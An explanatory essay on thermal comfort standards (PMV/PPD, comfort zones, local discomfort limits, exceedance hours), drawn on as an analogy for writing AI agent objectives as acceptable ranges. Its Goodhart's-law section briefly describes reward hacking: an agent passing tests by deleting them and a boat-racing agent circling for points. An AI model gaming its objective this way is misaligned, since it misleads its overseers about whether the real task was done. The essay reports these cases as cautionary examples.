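# Specifying acceptable ranges instead of targets: what thermal comfort standards teach about objectives for AI agents

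## Targets, ranges and the parts of a comfort standard

A thermal comfort standard defines which indoor conditions are good enough for the people in a building. Designers use it to plan heating and cooling, and building managers use it to check whether occupants are satisfied. It specifies a set of acceptable conditions over several variables rather than a single ideal temperature. These conditions should satisfy a stated majority of occupants, and the standard allows for some being dissatisfied. Comfort engineers have written objectives this way since 1966. People who build AI agents (software systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal) must also state what outcome they want, but they often state it as a quantity to make as large as possible.

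### Thirty people, one thermostat

Take an open-plan office with thirty people and one thermostat on the wall. Somebody has to choose a number for it.

Researchers usually measure how warm or cold people feel by asking them to vote on a seven-point scale: cold (-3), cool (-2), slightly cool (-1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3). *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 107,583 such field observations from 28 countries and sorted the votes into one-degree bins of indoor temperature. In most studies, the spread of votes within each bin was between half a point and two points, so people at nearly the same temperature reported different sensations.

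Suppose the thirty votes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the manager has found the temperature at which the average vote is exactly neutral, say 22°C in winter clothing. The survey rules from ASHRAE (2022), the American engineering society behind one of the main standards, count a sensation vote between -1.5 and +1.5 as satisfied. At 22°C, about two of the thirty people are still too cold and two too hot. Suppose the manager then raises the temperature to 24°C to help the two who are cold. Going by the European ranges that Olesen (2026) tabulates in *Indoor Environmental Quality*, two degrees moves the average vote of seated people in winter clothes by about half a point. That would leave roughly one person too cold and five too hot.

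So no setting suits everyone. But the two-degree mistake made only one or two more people unhappy. The number of unhappy people is almost constant near the best setting, so a manager gains very little by insisting on the exact optimum, and this is the practical reason to specify a range.

Wang and colleagues found that the neutral temperatures of men and women differ by 0.27°C, too little to matter for running a building, though women's votes on how warm they feel change more with each degree. Local climate shifted the neutral temperature by about 3.5°C. Clothing also has a large effect. In Olesen's table, the middle grade of comfort runs from 20 to 24°C for people in winter clothes and from 23 to 26°C for people in summer clothes, so the two ranges overlap by only one degree.

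### Six factors, of which the thermostat senses one

Comfort researchers reduce a person's thermal situation to six quantities, four belonging to the room and two to the person:

- Air temperature.
- Mean radiant temperature, roughly the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces as the body "sees" them. A cold window chills a person through warm air.
- Humidity, which affects how easily sweat evaporates.
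- Air speed.
- Metabolic rate, the heat a body produces, in units of met. Sitting quietly is 1 met and desk work about 1.2.
- Clothing insulation, in units of clo. A winter business outfit is around 1 clo and light summer clothes around 0.5.

A model then turns the six into a predicted average vote (PMV) and a predicted share of dissatisfied people (PPD).

An ordinary thermostat measures only air temperature, the first item on the list, and only where it hangs. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a guide for building owners, says that treating air temperature as a stand-in for comfort is "akin to calling baking soda a cake". Radiation carries about 40 to 60% of the heat that passes between occupants and their surroundings, while convection, the part that air temperature reflects, carries about 15%. The guide describes the lobby of a glass-walled high-rise on a day of -30°C, with the thermostat set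 to 22°C. The glass lowered the mean radiant temperature towards 15°C, and cold air falling off it left the air at 17°C. Engineers combine the air and radiant temperatures into one figure, the operative temperature, which in slow-moving air is near the midpoint of the two. For the concierge it was about 16°C, six degrees below the thermostat setting, and the concierge had brought in a heater and heavier clothes.

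### Setpoint, deadband, range, region

The number on the dial is the setpoint, the single temperature the controller is meant to maintain. A controller that responded to every deviation would switch equipment on and off all day, or alternate between heating and cooling. Designers therefore leave a deadband, a range in which the controller does nothing. If heating starts below 21°C and cooling starts above 24°C, the deadband is the three-degree range between them.

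A deadband is the temperature interval within which a controller stays idle. It is easy to confuse with an acceptable range, which is a claim that every temperature inside it is good enough for the people in the room. An engineer can set a deadband of a fifth of a degree inside an acceptable range of four degrees and waste energy on precision that hardly anyone notices. A deadband can also be so wide that the room drifts out of the acceptable range before the controller responds.

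Because comfort depends on six factors, a range for one variable is not enough. The standards therefore define an acceptable region, called the comfort zone, which is the set of combinations that count as good enough. Each factor's limits depend on the other factors. The upper limit on temperature, for example, depends on clothing and air speed, since warm air that would be stuffy in a still room can be pleasant under a fan.

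Some variables don't trade off like this. Jarek Kurnitski, presenting a model regulation for European governments, keeps warmth, air quality, light and noise as separate categories, arguing that more light cannot make up for poor ventilation. Under a rating scheme he describes, the whole building gets the grade of its worst category. The model regulation also allows temperatures in some buildings to fall outside the stated range for up to 5% of occupied hours. Anyone who specifies an acceptable region has to decide which variables may compensate for each other and how much deviation to allow.

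### Who writes the standards

ASHRAE Standard 55, whose current edition dates from 2023, defines comfort as a "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". It defines a satisfactory environment as one that more than 80% of occupants find satisfactory. (Earlier wording had "acceptable" for "satisfactory", and the standard treats the words as synonyms.) ISO 7730, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how to calculate the predicted vote. Its fourth edition, *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), replaced the 2005 text and dropped the sections on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity.

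The third document, EN 16798-1, is a European standard from 2019. According to Boerstra (2019), the European Commission asked for it so that energy calculations would rest on stated criteria for health and comfort. It covers air quality, lighting and noise as well as temperature, and it offers four categories of strictness instead of one region. The European Commission's *Technical building systems, indoor environmental quality and inspections* (2025) recommends Category II, "medium" expectation, for new buildings, and allows governments to refer to the looser Category III for existing buildings in use. Five technical committees agreed to the revision now under way (BSI, *Revision of EN 16798-1 Energy performance of buildings*), and Olesen expects the new version in 2028 or 2029.

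All three are voluntary until a government writes them into law.

Committees write comfort standards through a procedure that a designer working alone doesn't need. The notice at the front of a recent amendment from ASHRAE (2026) gives the American definition of consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, with every objection considered and an effort made to resolve it. The Standard 55 committee has 24 members, ten of whom had a vote on that amendment. Anyone can also comment on drafts. ASHRAE's *Public Review-Call for Comments* (2026) opened this one for thirty days from 26 June, and final approval came on 31 August. The change was small, a suggested survey question on whether a person tends to feel colder or hotter than others, partly to find people who would benefit from their own fan or heater.

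A second amendment of the same day, also from ASHRAE (2026), corrects the required number of survey replies, which had been too high for large buildings and too low for small ones. The old rule required more than 350 replies from a survey of a thousand occupants. The new rule uses the formula n = 96 / (1 + 95/P), where n is the required number of replies and P is the number of people in the target group. This gives 88 replies for a thousand people and about 23 for the office of thirty, where the old rule required 15.

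A single designer can pick the variables in an afternoon, but nobody else has standing to object, and the designer doesn't have to write down why humidity was left out. A committee's advantage is that other people can see its choices and criticize them, though this doesn't guarantee that the choices are right. Members must be technically qualified, so ordinary office workers are mostly represented only through data. Revision can also be slow. Twenty years passed between the last two editions of ISO 7730. Even when the experts agree with each other, only a survey can establish whether the occupants agree with them.

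### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

An AI agent needs an objective that a person or program can score. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number assigned to what the agent did. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they measure a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. Objectives written in plain words have the same problem. "Make the tests pass" is a proxy for "fix the program", and an agent can satisfy the proxy by deleting the tests.

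Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop working once people use it as a goal. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities broke down when governments tried to use them for control. A standard example in AI is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. Its reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and crashing into other boats. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

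Milder versions of this problem occur in buildings. In one overcooled meeting room in ASHRAE's guide, the occupants hung bags of ice over the temperature sensor so that the cooling would switch off. The ice changed the reading without changing the room, and a controller whose only objective was the reading could not distinguish the two. In a block of flats with too much glass, someone turned up the air temperature to make up for the cold windows. This dried the air, so someone added humidifiers, and water condensed on the glass and the sills. Each step improved the quantity being adjusted but worsened another that nobody was tracking.

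How badly this goes depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose each option open to an agent has a true value v, but the agent sees only a score u = v + e, where e is error. Suppose also that v and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. An agent that picks the highest score out of a thousand options gets, on average, a score of about 4.6, half of which is error. The remaining true value of 2.3 is still far better than a random pick. Now suppose instead that a few options have enormous errors, because of a broken sensor or a loophole in the scoring code. The highest score then almost always belongs to one of those, and its expected true value falls back towards zero, the average over all options. A longer search makes this more likely because it turns up more loopholes.

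An agent that accepted any option scoring above 2 would average about 1.3 in the first case, a full point less than the agent that chose the highest-scoring option. In the second case it would probably do better, because as long as loopholes are rare, most options that pass a modest threshold do so without exploiting one. Settling for "good enough" gives up some performance to protect against a bad outcome, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how wrong the measure can be at the extremes.

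Specifying a range doesn't fix a measure that leaves out something important. The flats with the wet window sills met the building code's temperature requirement throughout, but failed Standard 55. ASHRAE's guide also says that the minimum temperatures in building codes "have become maximums in practice". Builders trying to save money treat the lowest temperature the code allows as their target. An agent that is also optimizing something else, such as cost or speed, could do the same with any range. Does it help to write "good enough" instead of "best" into an agent's objective, and if so, what must be true of the variables, the margins and the agent?

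## How a comfort standard turns six variables into an acceptable region

The main standards all use a method that the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970. It first uses a heat balance to reduce the six variables to one number, the difference between the heat a person produces and the heat they lose to the room. One formula converts that difference into a predicted mean vote (PMV), and another converts the PMV into a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD). The standards committee then has to choose only how far the PMV may be from neutral. The comfort zone consists of every combination of the six variables that keeps the PMV within that limit.

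### Three hours in a uniform

*A larger statistical basis and a wider application area* (Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink, 2021) revisits the American experiments that supplied most of the votes behind the formula. In 1966 Nevins and colleagues tested 720 students in a climate chamber, in groups of five men and five women. The students sat still for three hours in identical uniforms of 0.6 clo, at a constant temperature between 18.9 and 27.8°C, and voted on the seven-point scale. A year later McNall and colleagues tested 420 students at three higher levels of activity, up to 2.7 met, in rooms as cool as 12.2°C. Fanger repeated the seated experiment in Denmark with 128 students and 128 elderly people, for a total of 1,396 people across the experiments.

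The experimenters varied temperature, humidity and activity, but the American students all wore the same clothes. The model's predictions for a person in a business suit therefore come from physics and the assumption that people doing the same activity with the same heat imbalance feel equally warm. If that assumption holds, experiments with one outfit are enough to predict how warm people feel in any other.

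van Hoof (2008) points out in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort* that Fanger built the model on college-aged people for unchanging conditions in air-conditioned buildings, while engineers want to use it for everyone everywhere. But ASHRAE's handbook reports no difference in preferred temperature between groups with mean ages from 21 to 84 in Danish and American laboratory experiments, though older people may be more sensitive to departures from that temperature.

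### The heat balance

Fanger's central quantity is the thermal load, L, which is the heat a person produces minus the heat they would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating stayed at the levels people find comfortable for their activity. For desk work, those levels are a skin temperature of about 33.7°C and enough sweat to carry away 5 watts per square metre of body surface. If L is zero, the person can stay at those levels without effort. If L is positive, the body has to send more blood to the skin or sweat more. Fanger assumed that the harder the body has to work to lose heat, the warmer the person feels.

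The equation is the same in ISO 7730 and in *Influence of the Thermal Environment on Occupational Health and Safety*, a case study from the car industry. L equals the first row of the table below minus all the others. The right-hand column shows the calculation for an office worker in winter clothes (1.2 met, 1 clo), with air and surfaces at 22°C, 50% humidity and an air speed of 0.1 metres per second.

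| Heat flow | Formula | Example, W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Heat produced | M − W | 70.0 |
| Moisture passing through the skin | 0.00305 × [5733 − 6.99(M − W) − p_a] | 12.0 |
| Sweat | 0.42 × [(M − W) − 58.15] | 5.0 |
| Moisture in the breath | 0.000017 × M × (5867 − p_a) | 5.4 |
| Warming of the breath | 0.0014 × M × (34 − t_a) | 1.2 |
| Radiation | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ × f_cl × [(t_cl + 273)⁴ − (t_r + 273)⁴] | 23.2 |
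| Convection | f_cl × h_c × (t_cl − t_a) | 21.3 |

The symbols are:

- M, the metabolic rate in watts per square metre (1 met is 58.2), and W, the part of it that goes into mechanical work, which is close to zero in an office.
- t_a, the air temperature, and t_r, the mean radiant temperature, both in °C.
- p_a, the pressure of water vapour in the air, in pascals. This is where humidity enters.
- I_cl, the clothing insulation, in m²·K/W (1 clo is 0.155).
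- f_cl, the surface area of the clothed body divided by that of the bare body. It equals 1.00 + 1.29 × I_cl for clothing up to about half a clo, and 1.05 + 0.645 × I_cl above that.
- h_c, the convection coefficient. It is the larger of 2.38 × (the difference between t_cl and t_a)^0.25, for still air, and 12.1 × √v_ar, for moving air, where v_ar is the air speed relative to the body in metres per second.
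- t_cl, the temperature of the clothing's outer surface, which equals 35.7 − 0.028(M − W) − I_cl × (radiation + convection).

Radiation and convection both depend on t_cl, which also depends on them, so a computer starts from a guess for t_cl and repeats the calculation until the value settles, here at 26.8°C.

The worker produces 70 watts per square metre and would lose 68, so L is about +2. Radiation and convection carry similar amounts of the heat lost. A breakdown in ASHRAE's journal shows a similar split for a person standing at 22°C, with 39% of the heat leaving by radiation and 29% by convection.

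### From imbalance to average vote

The thermal load is in watts, and the votes are in points on a scale. Fanger had to find out how many points a watt is worth. For each of the four activity levels in the experiments, Fanger plotted the average vote against the load and measured the slope where the vote was neutral. The slope was much steeper for people sitting still than for people moving about. Fanger then drew a falling exponential curve through the slopes, which gives

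PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036 × M) + 0.028) × L

The bracket is the number of scale points per watt per square metre of surplus heat. It is 0.065 for a resting person, so a surplus of about 15 watts per square metre raises the average vote by one point. At 2.7 met, a one-point rise takes about 34 watts per square metre. For the office worker in the table, the bracket is 0.052 and the PMV is about +0.1, which is almost neutral.

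The constants are less exact than they look. They describe a curve through four points, and Fanger made it pass through the point for sitting people because that point was based on far more subjects. The other three seemed to suggest that the slope reached a minimum and rose again, which Fanger thought unlikely. Roelofsen and colleagues also found two apparent mistakes in Fanger's use of the activity data. In one, he seems to have used a regression line for men only where he needed one for both sexes. They redid the derivation with both mistakes corrected, and replaced the data from Nevins's 720 students with data from 1,600 students whom Rohles had tested over a wider range of temperatures. The new bracket is 0.337 × e^(−0.051 × M) + 0.033.

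For people sitting in the chamber uniform, the old formula predicts an average vote within half a point of neutral from about 24.0 to 27.0°C. The new formula predicts the same from about 23.6 to 27.4°C. Choosing different students therefore widens the acceptable range by more than a quarter, even with the same half-point limit. The difference is harmless in a building with a setpoint near the middle of the range, but it matters to a manager who wants to save energy by keeping the temperature near the edge.

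ISO also limits the formula to PMV between -2 and +2, activity from 0.8 to 4 met, clothing up to 2 clo, air temperatures from 10 to 30°C and air speeds up to 1 metre per second. The formula still produces a number outside those limits, and engineers regularly use the result, according to Roelofsen and colleagues.

### Why somebody is always dissatisfied

For the PPD, Fanger counted as dissatisfied anyone who voted cool, cold, warm or hot, that is, 2 or more points from neutral. The share of such people at a given average vote is

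PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

When PMV is zero the exponential equals one and PPD is 100 − 95, or 5%. That explains the arithmetic of the floor but not the reason for it. The reason is that people in the same room spread out around their average. ASHRAE describes the formula as a probit fit, a statistical method that assumes an underlying bell curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.77 points does in fact reproduce it closely, if everyone more than 1.5 points from neutral rounds their vote to 2 or more:

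| PMV | PPD from the formula | Bell curve: too cold | Bell curve: too hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.7 | 15.3% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.1% | under 0.1% | 25.7% |

At the best setting, one person in forty is still too cold and one in forty is too hot. Warming the room helps the people who are cold but makes the others more uncomfortable. These are mostly lasting differences between people. When Fanger measured the same subjects' preferred temperatures on four different days, they varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.6°C, according to ASHRAE's handbook.

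The two tails also explain why the curve is flat in the middle. Moving the average from 0 to 0.2 adds 2 points to the hot tail but takes more than 1 point off the cold tail, so total dissatisfaction rises by less than one percentage point. By 0.5 the cold tail is nearly empty and can offset little of the growth in the hot tail, so moving from 0.5 to 0.7 raises total dissatisfaction by 5 percentage points. Near neutral the formula is roughly 5 + 21 × PMV², so halving a small error removes three-quarters of the avoidable dissatisfaction, which is already small.

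The bell curve only approximates the votes. In ISO's counts from 1,300 subjects, 60% of people vote exactly neutral when the average vote is neutral, whereas the curve gives 49%. More importantly, the 5% comes from people in identical conditions. In the open-plan office of thirty, where clothes and activity vary, about four people (13%) were dissatisfied even at the best setting. A correct PPD still predicts dissatisfaction only among people who resemble the occupant assumed in the calculation.

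### The boundary and the trades inside it

ASHRAE's acceptable range is a PMV between -0.5 and +0.5, which corresponds to a PPD of up to about 10%. The standard's stated aim is to satisfy 80% of occupants, which leaves room for discomfort that PMV doesn't measure. A room fails as soon as its PMV passes +0.5, although dissatisfaction rises only gradually there. Going from +0.49 to +0.51 adds less than half a percentage point. All conditions within the range count equally, so a designer can pick the cheapest.

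Once the other variables are fixed, the limit becomes a range of temperatures. For the office worker in winter clothes, each degree changes the PMV by about 0.22 points, so the acceptable range is about four and a half degrees wide. ISO's design table rounds this to 22 ± 2°C. For shop staff in winter, at 1.6 met, the table gives 20 ± 3°C. This range is lower because active people produce more heat, and wider because each degree affects their comfort less. A range copied from one kind of building to another would be wrong in both width and position.

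If any of the other variables changes, the range moves:

- If the walls are colder, warmer air can make up for it, because what counts is the operative temperature. Surfaces at 20°C and air at 24°C are about as good as 22°C throughout.
- If the sun falls directly on an occupant, the range shifts down.
- If the air is more humid, the range shifts down a little. ISO equates 10 percentage points of relative humidity with 0.3°C.
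- If the air moves faster, the range shifts up. ASHRAE's handbook allows air movement to offset up to 3°C above the warm limit.

An acceptable region can lack a limit where people might expect one, as it does for humidity. ASHRAE's 2013 edition capped the moisture in the air, but the current text sets no upper or lower humidity limit for thermal comfort, on the grounds that nobody has established one. Very dry air irritates the eyes and skin, which ASHRAE classes as a non-thermal problem. Very damp air is harder to deal with because the region's boundary is based on votes about feeling hot or cold, which may not capture all the discomfort. According to the handbook, thermal sensation is no longer a reliable guide to comfort in such air, since people mind damp skin and clinging clothes as well as the heat.

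By ASHRAE's rule of thumb, an extra 0.1 clo of clothing lowers the comfort zone by about 0.8°C, and an extra 0.1 met of activity lowers it by about 0.5°C.

Suppose a designer assumed 1 clo and 1.2 met for the office of thirty and arrived at a range of 20 to 24°C. The staff actually dress more lightly, at 0.8 clo. Each 0.1 clo less raises the zone by 0.8°C, so the zone for people at their desks moves up by 1.6°C, to between 21.6 and 25.6°C. A few of the staff are on their feet for much of the day, at about 1.4 met. Each extra 0.1 met lowers the zone by 0.5°C, so theirs is 1.0°C lower, between 20.6 and 24.6°C. The temperatures that suit both groups run from 21.6 to 24.6°C. A setpoint of 21°C, which was inside the original range, is now too cold for most of the office.

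The clothing half of this rule seems too strong for office work. In ISO's table, changing from summer to winter clothes, a difference of 0.5 clo, lowers the best temperature by 2.5°C. ASHRAE's rule would lower it by 4°C. An older rule in the handbook, 1°F (0.56°C) per 0.1 clo, gives 2.8°C, which is closer to ISO's figure. For activity, the newer rule fits better. Its 0.5°C per 0.1 met agrees with ISO's winter figures for offices and shops, whereas the handbook's rule gives only 0.14°C. In the office example, the two clothing rules differ by about half a degree. The full equation, for which ASHRAE publishes the code, gives a closer answer.

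### Limits that no average can buy off

A heat balance adds up gains and losses over the whole body, so it can give the same PMV for a room at a uniform 22°C and for a room with a hot ceiling and a cold floor. A controller that used only the PMV would accept both rooms, even though a person sitting in the second would be uncomfortable.

The standards deal with this through separate limits on local discomfort, meaning an unwanted chill or warmth on one part of the body. To find these limits, researchers had to separate local discomfort from feeling too warm or too cold overall. In a 1979 experiment described in ASHRAE's handbook, seated subjects could adjust the room temperature whenever they liked while the experimenters held the temperature difference between head and ankle height constant, so any remaining discomfort came from that difference. The main studies of uneven thermal radiation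 likewise used seated people who felt neutral overall.

These are the limits in ISO's middle category:

| Source of discomfort | Limit | Dissatisfied at most |
|---|---|---|
| Draught | Depends on air speed, temperature and turbulence | 20% |
| Air warmer at the head than at the ankles | 3°C | 5% |
| Floor temperature | 19 to 29°C | 10% |
| Warm ceiling | 5°C of radiant asymmetry | 5% |
| Cool wall or window | 10°C of radiant asymmetry | 5% |
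| Cool ceiling | 14°C of radiant asymmetry | 5% |
| Warm wall | 23°C of radiant asymmetry | 5% |

Radiant asymmetry is the difference between the radiant temperatures on opposite sides of a person. People tolerate more than four times as much asymmetry from a warm wall as from a warm ceiling, so a single limit for all surfaces would be far too strict for warm walls or too lax for warm ceilings.

For draughts, the predicted percentage of people bothered is

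DR = (34 − t) × (v − 0.05)^0.62 × (0.37 × v × Tu + 3.14)

where t is the local air temperature in °C, v the local air speed in metres per second and Tu the turbulence intensity, a measure of how gusty the air is, in percent. At 20°C and the usual turbulence of 40%, an air speed of only 0.16 metres per second is enough to bother 20% of people. The same air movement that relieves someone who is hot annoys someone who is neutral or cool. ASHRAE therefore caps the air speed at 0.20 metres per second when the operative temperature is below 23°C, unless the occupants control the air movement themselves.

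The ISO standard accepts 20% of people being dissatisfied with draughts but only 5% with a warm ceiling. ISO explains that some requirements are harder to meet than others, and that the percentages balance keeping complaints low against what existing technology can deliver. The margins therefore partly reflect how hard each requirement is to meet, so they are not a reliable ranking of how much each discomfort matters.

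The limits also change as evidence comes in. ASHRAE used to allow a temperature difference between head and ankles of up to 3°C for seated people and 4°C for standing people. *Addendum a to Standard 55-2020* (2021) replaced both limits with a formula, which the committee set so that 5% of people would be dissatisfied.

A room must meet all of these limits at once, as well as the PMV limit. A comfortable floor temperature doesn't make a stronger draught acceptable. It is less clear how many people will be dissatisfied when a room has several problems together. ISO says not to add the percentages, because the person who feels the draught is often the one who feels the cold window. But ASHRAE's handbook cites an experiment in which the effects of draughts and uneven radiation were independent and did add up. If 10% of people are dissatisfied with the overall temperature and 10% with something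 local, the total could be from 10 to 20%, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and ASHRAE assumes 20%.

According to the flow chart in ASHRAE's journal, which describes the 2017 edition, the limits on local discomfort apply only when the representative occupant is below 1.3 met and wears less than 0.7 clo. This is reasonable, since active and well-wrapped people notice local chills less. But a designer who assumes 1 clo for winter also switches off the checks for draughts and cold windows in the season when they matter most. If the staff then work in shirtsleeves, the temperature range will be wrong and nobody will have applied the limits that would have protected them.

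### Limits on change

The PMV formula describes steady conditions, but ISO lets engineers apply it to slightly fluctuating ones if they use averages over the previous hour. The standards also limit the size of the swings, because a room that swung between 18 and 26°C every ten minutes would still have an acceptable hourly average.

ASHRAE lets temperature vary by at most 1.1°C peak to peak in cycles of up to 15 minutes. For slower changes, the operative temperature may move by at most 1.1°C in any 15 minutes and 2.2°C in any hour. These limits apply only to changes that the individual occupant doesn't control. ISO has nearly the same threshold for cycles, finding no effect on comfort below 1°C. But for slow drifts, the 2023 draft of ISO's current edition treats the temperature as steady if it changes by less than 4°C an hour, almost double ASHRAE's hourly limit.

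The PMV's accuracy after a sudden temperature change also depends on the direction of the change. After a step up, the PMV matches how warm people feel immediately. After a step down, people feel colder than the PMV predicts for about half an hour. A controller that abruptly cooled an overheated room could therefore cause half an hour of complaints, even though the new temperature meets the standard.

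Under the ISO standard, every spot in the occupied part of the room should also stay within the range at all times, including during fluctuations caused by the control system. If the range is 20 to 24°C and the equipment makes the room temperature cycle over a span of 1.1°C, the average has to lie between about 20.6 and 23.4°C. A cold corner narrows those limits further.

### Writing down who the room is for

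An engineer can measure the room's four variables, but clothing and activity depend on the occupants, who in a new building haven't moved in yet. The designer has to guess these two, and the guess shifts the whole acceptable region. ASHRAE gives this reason in the foreword to the 2023 edition for not mandating any operating setpoints. The standard fixes the method and the PMV limit, and the temperatures follow from what the designer assumes about the occupants.

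The designer starts from a representative occupant, whom ASHRAE defines as an individual, or a composite of several people, typical of those who spend at least 15 minutes in the space. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that a designer may not use one average activity level for people who differ by more than 0.1 met. So someone who sits and reads (1.0 met) and someone who sits and files (1.2 met) need separate calculations. By the rule of thumb, their comfort zones are a degree apart, a difference that an average would hide.

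ASHRAE then requires the designer to document the clothing, activity, air speed, humidity and operative temperature assumed for both the heating and the cooling season. Where the standard's activity table gives a range, the designer must explain why they chose a particular value. The documents must also state how many hours conditions are expected to fall outside the comfort zone, and include at least a written argument for why draughts, cold floors and similar sources of discomfort are unlikely to exceed their limits. ASHRAE supplies an example spreadsheet for this documentation with the 2023 edition.

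The record is useful because the clothing estimate is uncertain and easy to manipulate. ISO's strictest category requires a PMV within 0.2 of neutral, or about ±1°C in a winter office. ISO acknowledges that instruments are barely accurate enough to verify this. An error of 0.2 clo, roughly one thin sweater, shifts the zone by 1°C or more, which can be as large as the whole margin. A designer who wanted to save on heating could also assume heavier clothes, which would reduce the lower temperature limit without changing the formula or the threshold.

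Documentation lets somebody else find this problem, though it doesn't prevent it. If a building manager knows only that the range is 20 to 24°C and gets complaints at 21°C, they can't tell whether the staff are fussy or the range is wrong. With the assumed clothing insulation of 1 clo in the design file, the manager can walk through the office, see people in shirts, and recalculate the range. ASHRAE also requires the designer to state in the file if the design leaves any representative occupant without satisfactory conditions.

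## Deciding how much dissatisfaction to allow, and checking who bears it

A comfort specification allows a certain share of people to be dissatisfied while the room is inside the comfort zone, and allows the room to be outside that zone for a certain share of hours. A committee has to choose both numbers. Neither determines who will be uncomfortable, so a building can meet both while the same few people are cold all year.

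### How 10% and 10% make 80%

The PMV limit of ±0.5 allows about 10% of people to be too hot or too cold overall. ASHRAE set its limits on draughts, cold floors and other local discomfort so that these together would leave at most another 10% dissatisfied. The requirement to satisfy 80% comes from adding the two, which gives 20% dissatisfied.

If the two kinds of discomfort were independent, the total would be 19%, so ignoring the overlap makes little difference. In the office of thirty, the allowance is six people either way.

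The second 10% is less well supported than the first. *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings* (Li, Parkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes it as "assumed", and ASHRAE's limits don't guarantee it. For example, ASHRAE limits air speed at the ankles to the speed at which it expects 20% of people to be dissatisfied. A room at that limit reaches the full 20% allowance before counting anyone who is too hot. If 10% are also uncomfortable overall, the total is 28%, assuming independence. The 80% figure therefore describes a room that is well inside most of its limits.

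ASHRAE also gives a simpler justification. In field studies, roughly 80% of people were satisfied with conditions inside the comfort zone. ASHRAE suggests that some of the other 20% are unhappy for reasons the PMV leaves out, such as having no control over the temperature. If so, the second 10% is partly a margin for causes of dissatisfaction that nobody has modelled.

### Classes A, B and C

The 2005 edition of ISO 7730 offered three levels of strictness. The European categories I, II and III use the same PMV limits. This table combines the ISO limits, as Li and colleagues give them, with the winter temperatures that Olesen lists for the European categories in an earlier article on men's and women's thermal comfort:

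| Class | PMV | PPD | Summer office | Winter office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (I) | ±0.2 | under 6% | 23.5–25.5°C | 21–23°C |
| B (II) | ±0.5 | under 10% | 23–26°C | 20–24°C |
| C (III) | ±0.7 | under 15% | 22–27°C | 19–25°C |

In the 2025 edition, ISO puts its example categories in an informative annex, so they are guidance rather than requirements.

Carlucci, Erba and colleagues point out in *ASHRAE Likelihood of Dissatisfaction* that the European standards originally meant Category I only for fragile people in hospitals and care homes. Clients nevertheless tend to assume that class A is the best. The original restriction makes sense because an office worker who is slightly cold can put on a sweater, but a bedridden patient may not be able to, so a hospital has reason to allow less dissatisfaction.

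The stricter class also uses more energy. Carlucci and colleagues cite estimates that moving from Category I to II saves 10 to 40% of the energy, and from I to III 20 to 66%. In the office of thirty, the PPD formula predicts between four and five dissatisfied people at the edge of class C, three at the edge of B and just under two at the edge of A. So by paying for class A instead of class C, the manager satisfies at best about three more people, and real occupants may not notice any difference.

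It is also hard to tell which class a room is in. Carlucci and colleagues report that measurement errors permitted by the international rules on instruments can make the PMV uncertain by more than the width of class A, or even of class B. ISO's 2005 edition therefore allowed engineers to check the temperature range instead. But class A's temperature and PMV ranges don't quite match. In summer, class B allows a deviation of 1.5°C, which corresponds to 0.5 points of PMV. At that rate, the 1°C allowed in class A corresponds to about 0.33 points, more than the class's limit of 0.2.

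### How many hours outside the range

Exceedance hours are the occupied hours when conditions are outside the comfort zone. Designers allow some because a cooling system big enough for the hottest afternoon in twenty years would cost a lot and be larger than needed on all other days.

Suppose the office of thirty is occupied for 2,000 hours a year. The *Model Indoor Environmental Quality regulation* (2025) from Nordic Ventilation Group, REHVA and Eurovent, which Kurnitski presented, allows 5% of occupied time outside the range, or 100 hours. This allowance is mainly for buildings that lack room thermostats or enough heating and cooling power to maintain the set temperature. *Acceptable deviations*, a guidance note from the British building certification scheme BREEAM, lets assessors accept 6%, or 120 hours, if the design team uses the European standard. Since July 2025, assessors can no longer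 accept this for designs that use ISO 7730.

In the European Commission's voluntary sustainability framework, designers report the percentage of time that a building spends outside 18 to 27°C (Dodd, Donatello and Cordella, 2020, *Level(s) indicator 4.2*). They do this once with mechanical cooling and once without, to find out how well the walls, windows and shading would keep the temperature in range on their own.

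A count of hours over the limit treats half a degree too warm the same as six degrees too warm. One remedy is to count degree-hours, multiplying each hour by the number of degrees over the limit. The model regulation allows homes 150 degree-hours above 26°C. An hour at 28.3°C uses 2.3 of them, and an hour at 27.4°C uses 1.4. However, 150 hours at 27°C and 25 hours at 32°C both use the full allowance, although the second is much worse for an elderly resident.

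The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), a British professional body, deals with this by combining several limits. IES's *Adaptive comfort criteria*, the help page of a company that makes building simulation software, sets out the three tests in CIBSE's method for summer overheating:

- The temperature may be 1°C or more above the acceptable maximum for at most 3% of occupied hours.
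- The degree-hours above the maximum may not exceed 6 in any one day.
- The temperature may never be more than 4°C above the maximum.

According to IES, a room counts as overheating if it fails two of the three tests, so the "never" in the third test is not absolute. A room that spent a single hour at 5°C over the maximum would fail only that test and would pass overall. But a room that hot has usually been well over the maximum for several hours, so it fails the daily test too.

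For homes, CIBSE has a separate method in which a building must pass every test. The UK government's *Research into overheating in new homes phase 1* describes a 3% limit on hours for living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms, plus a limit of 26°C for bedrooms at night. A home with bedrooms that are too hot at night therefore fails even if its kitchen stays cool during the day.

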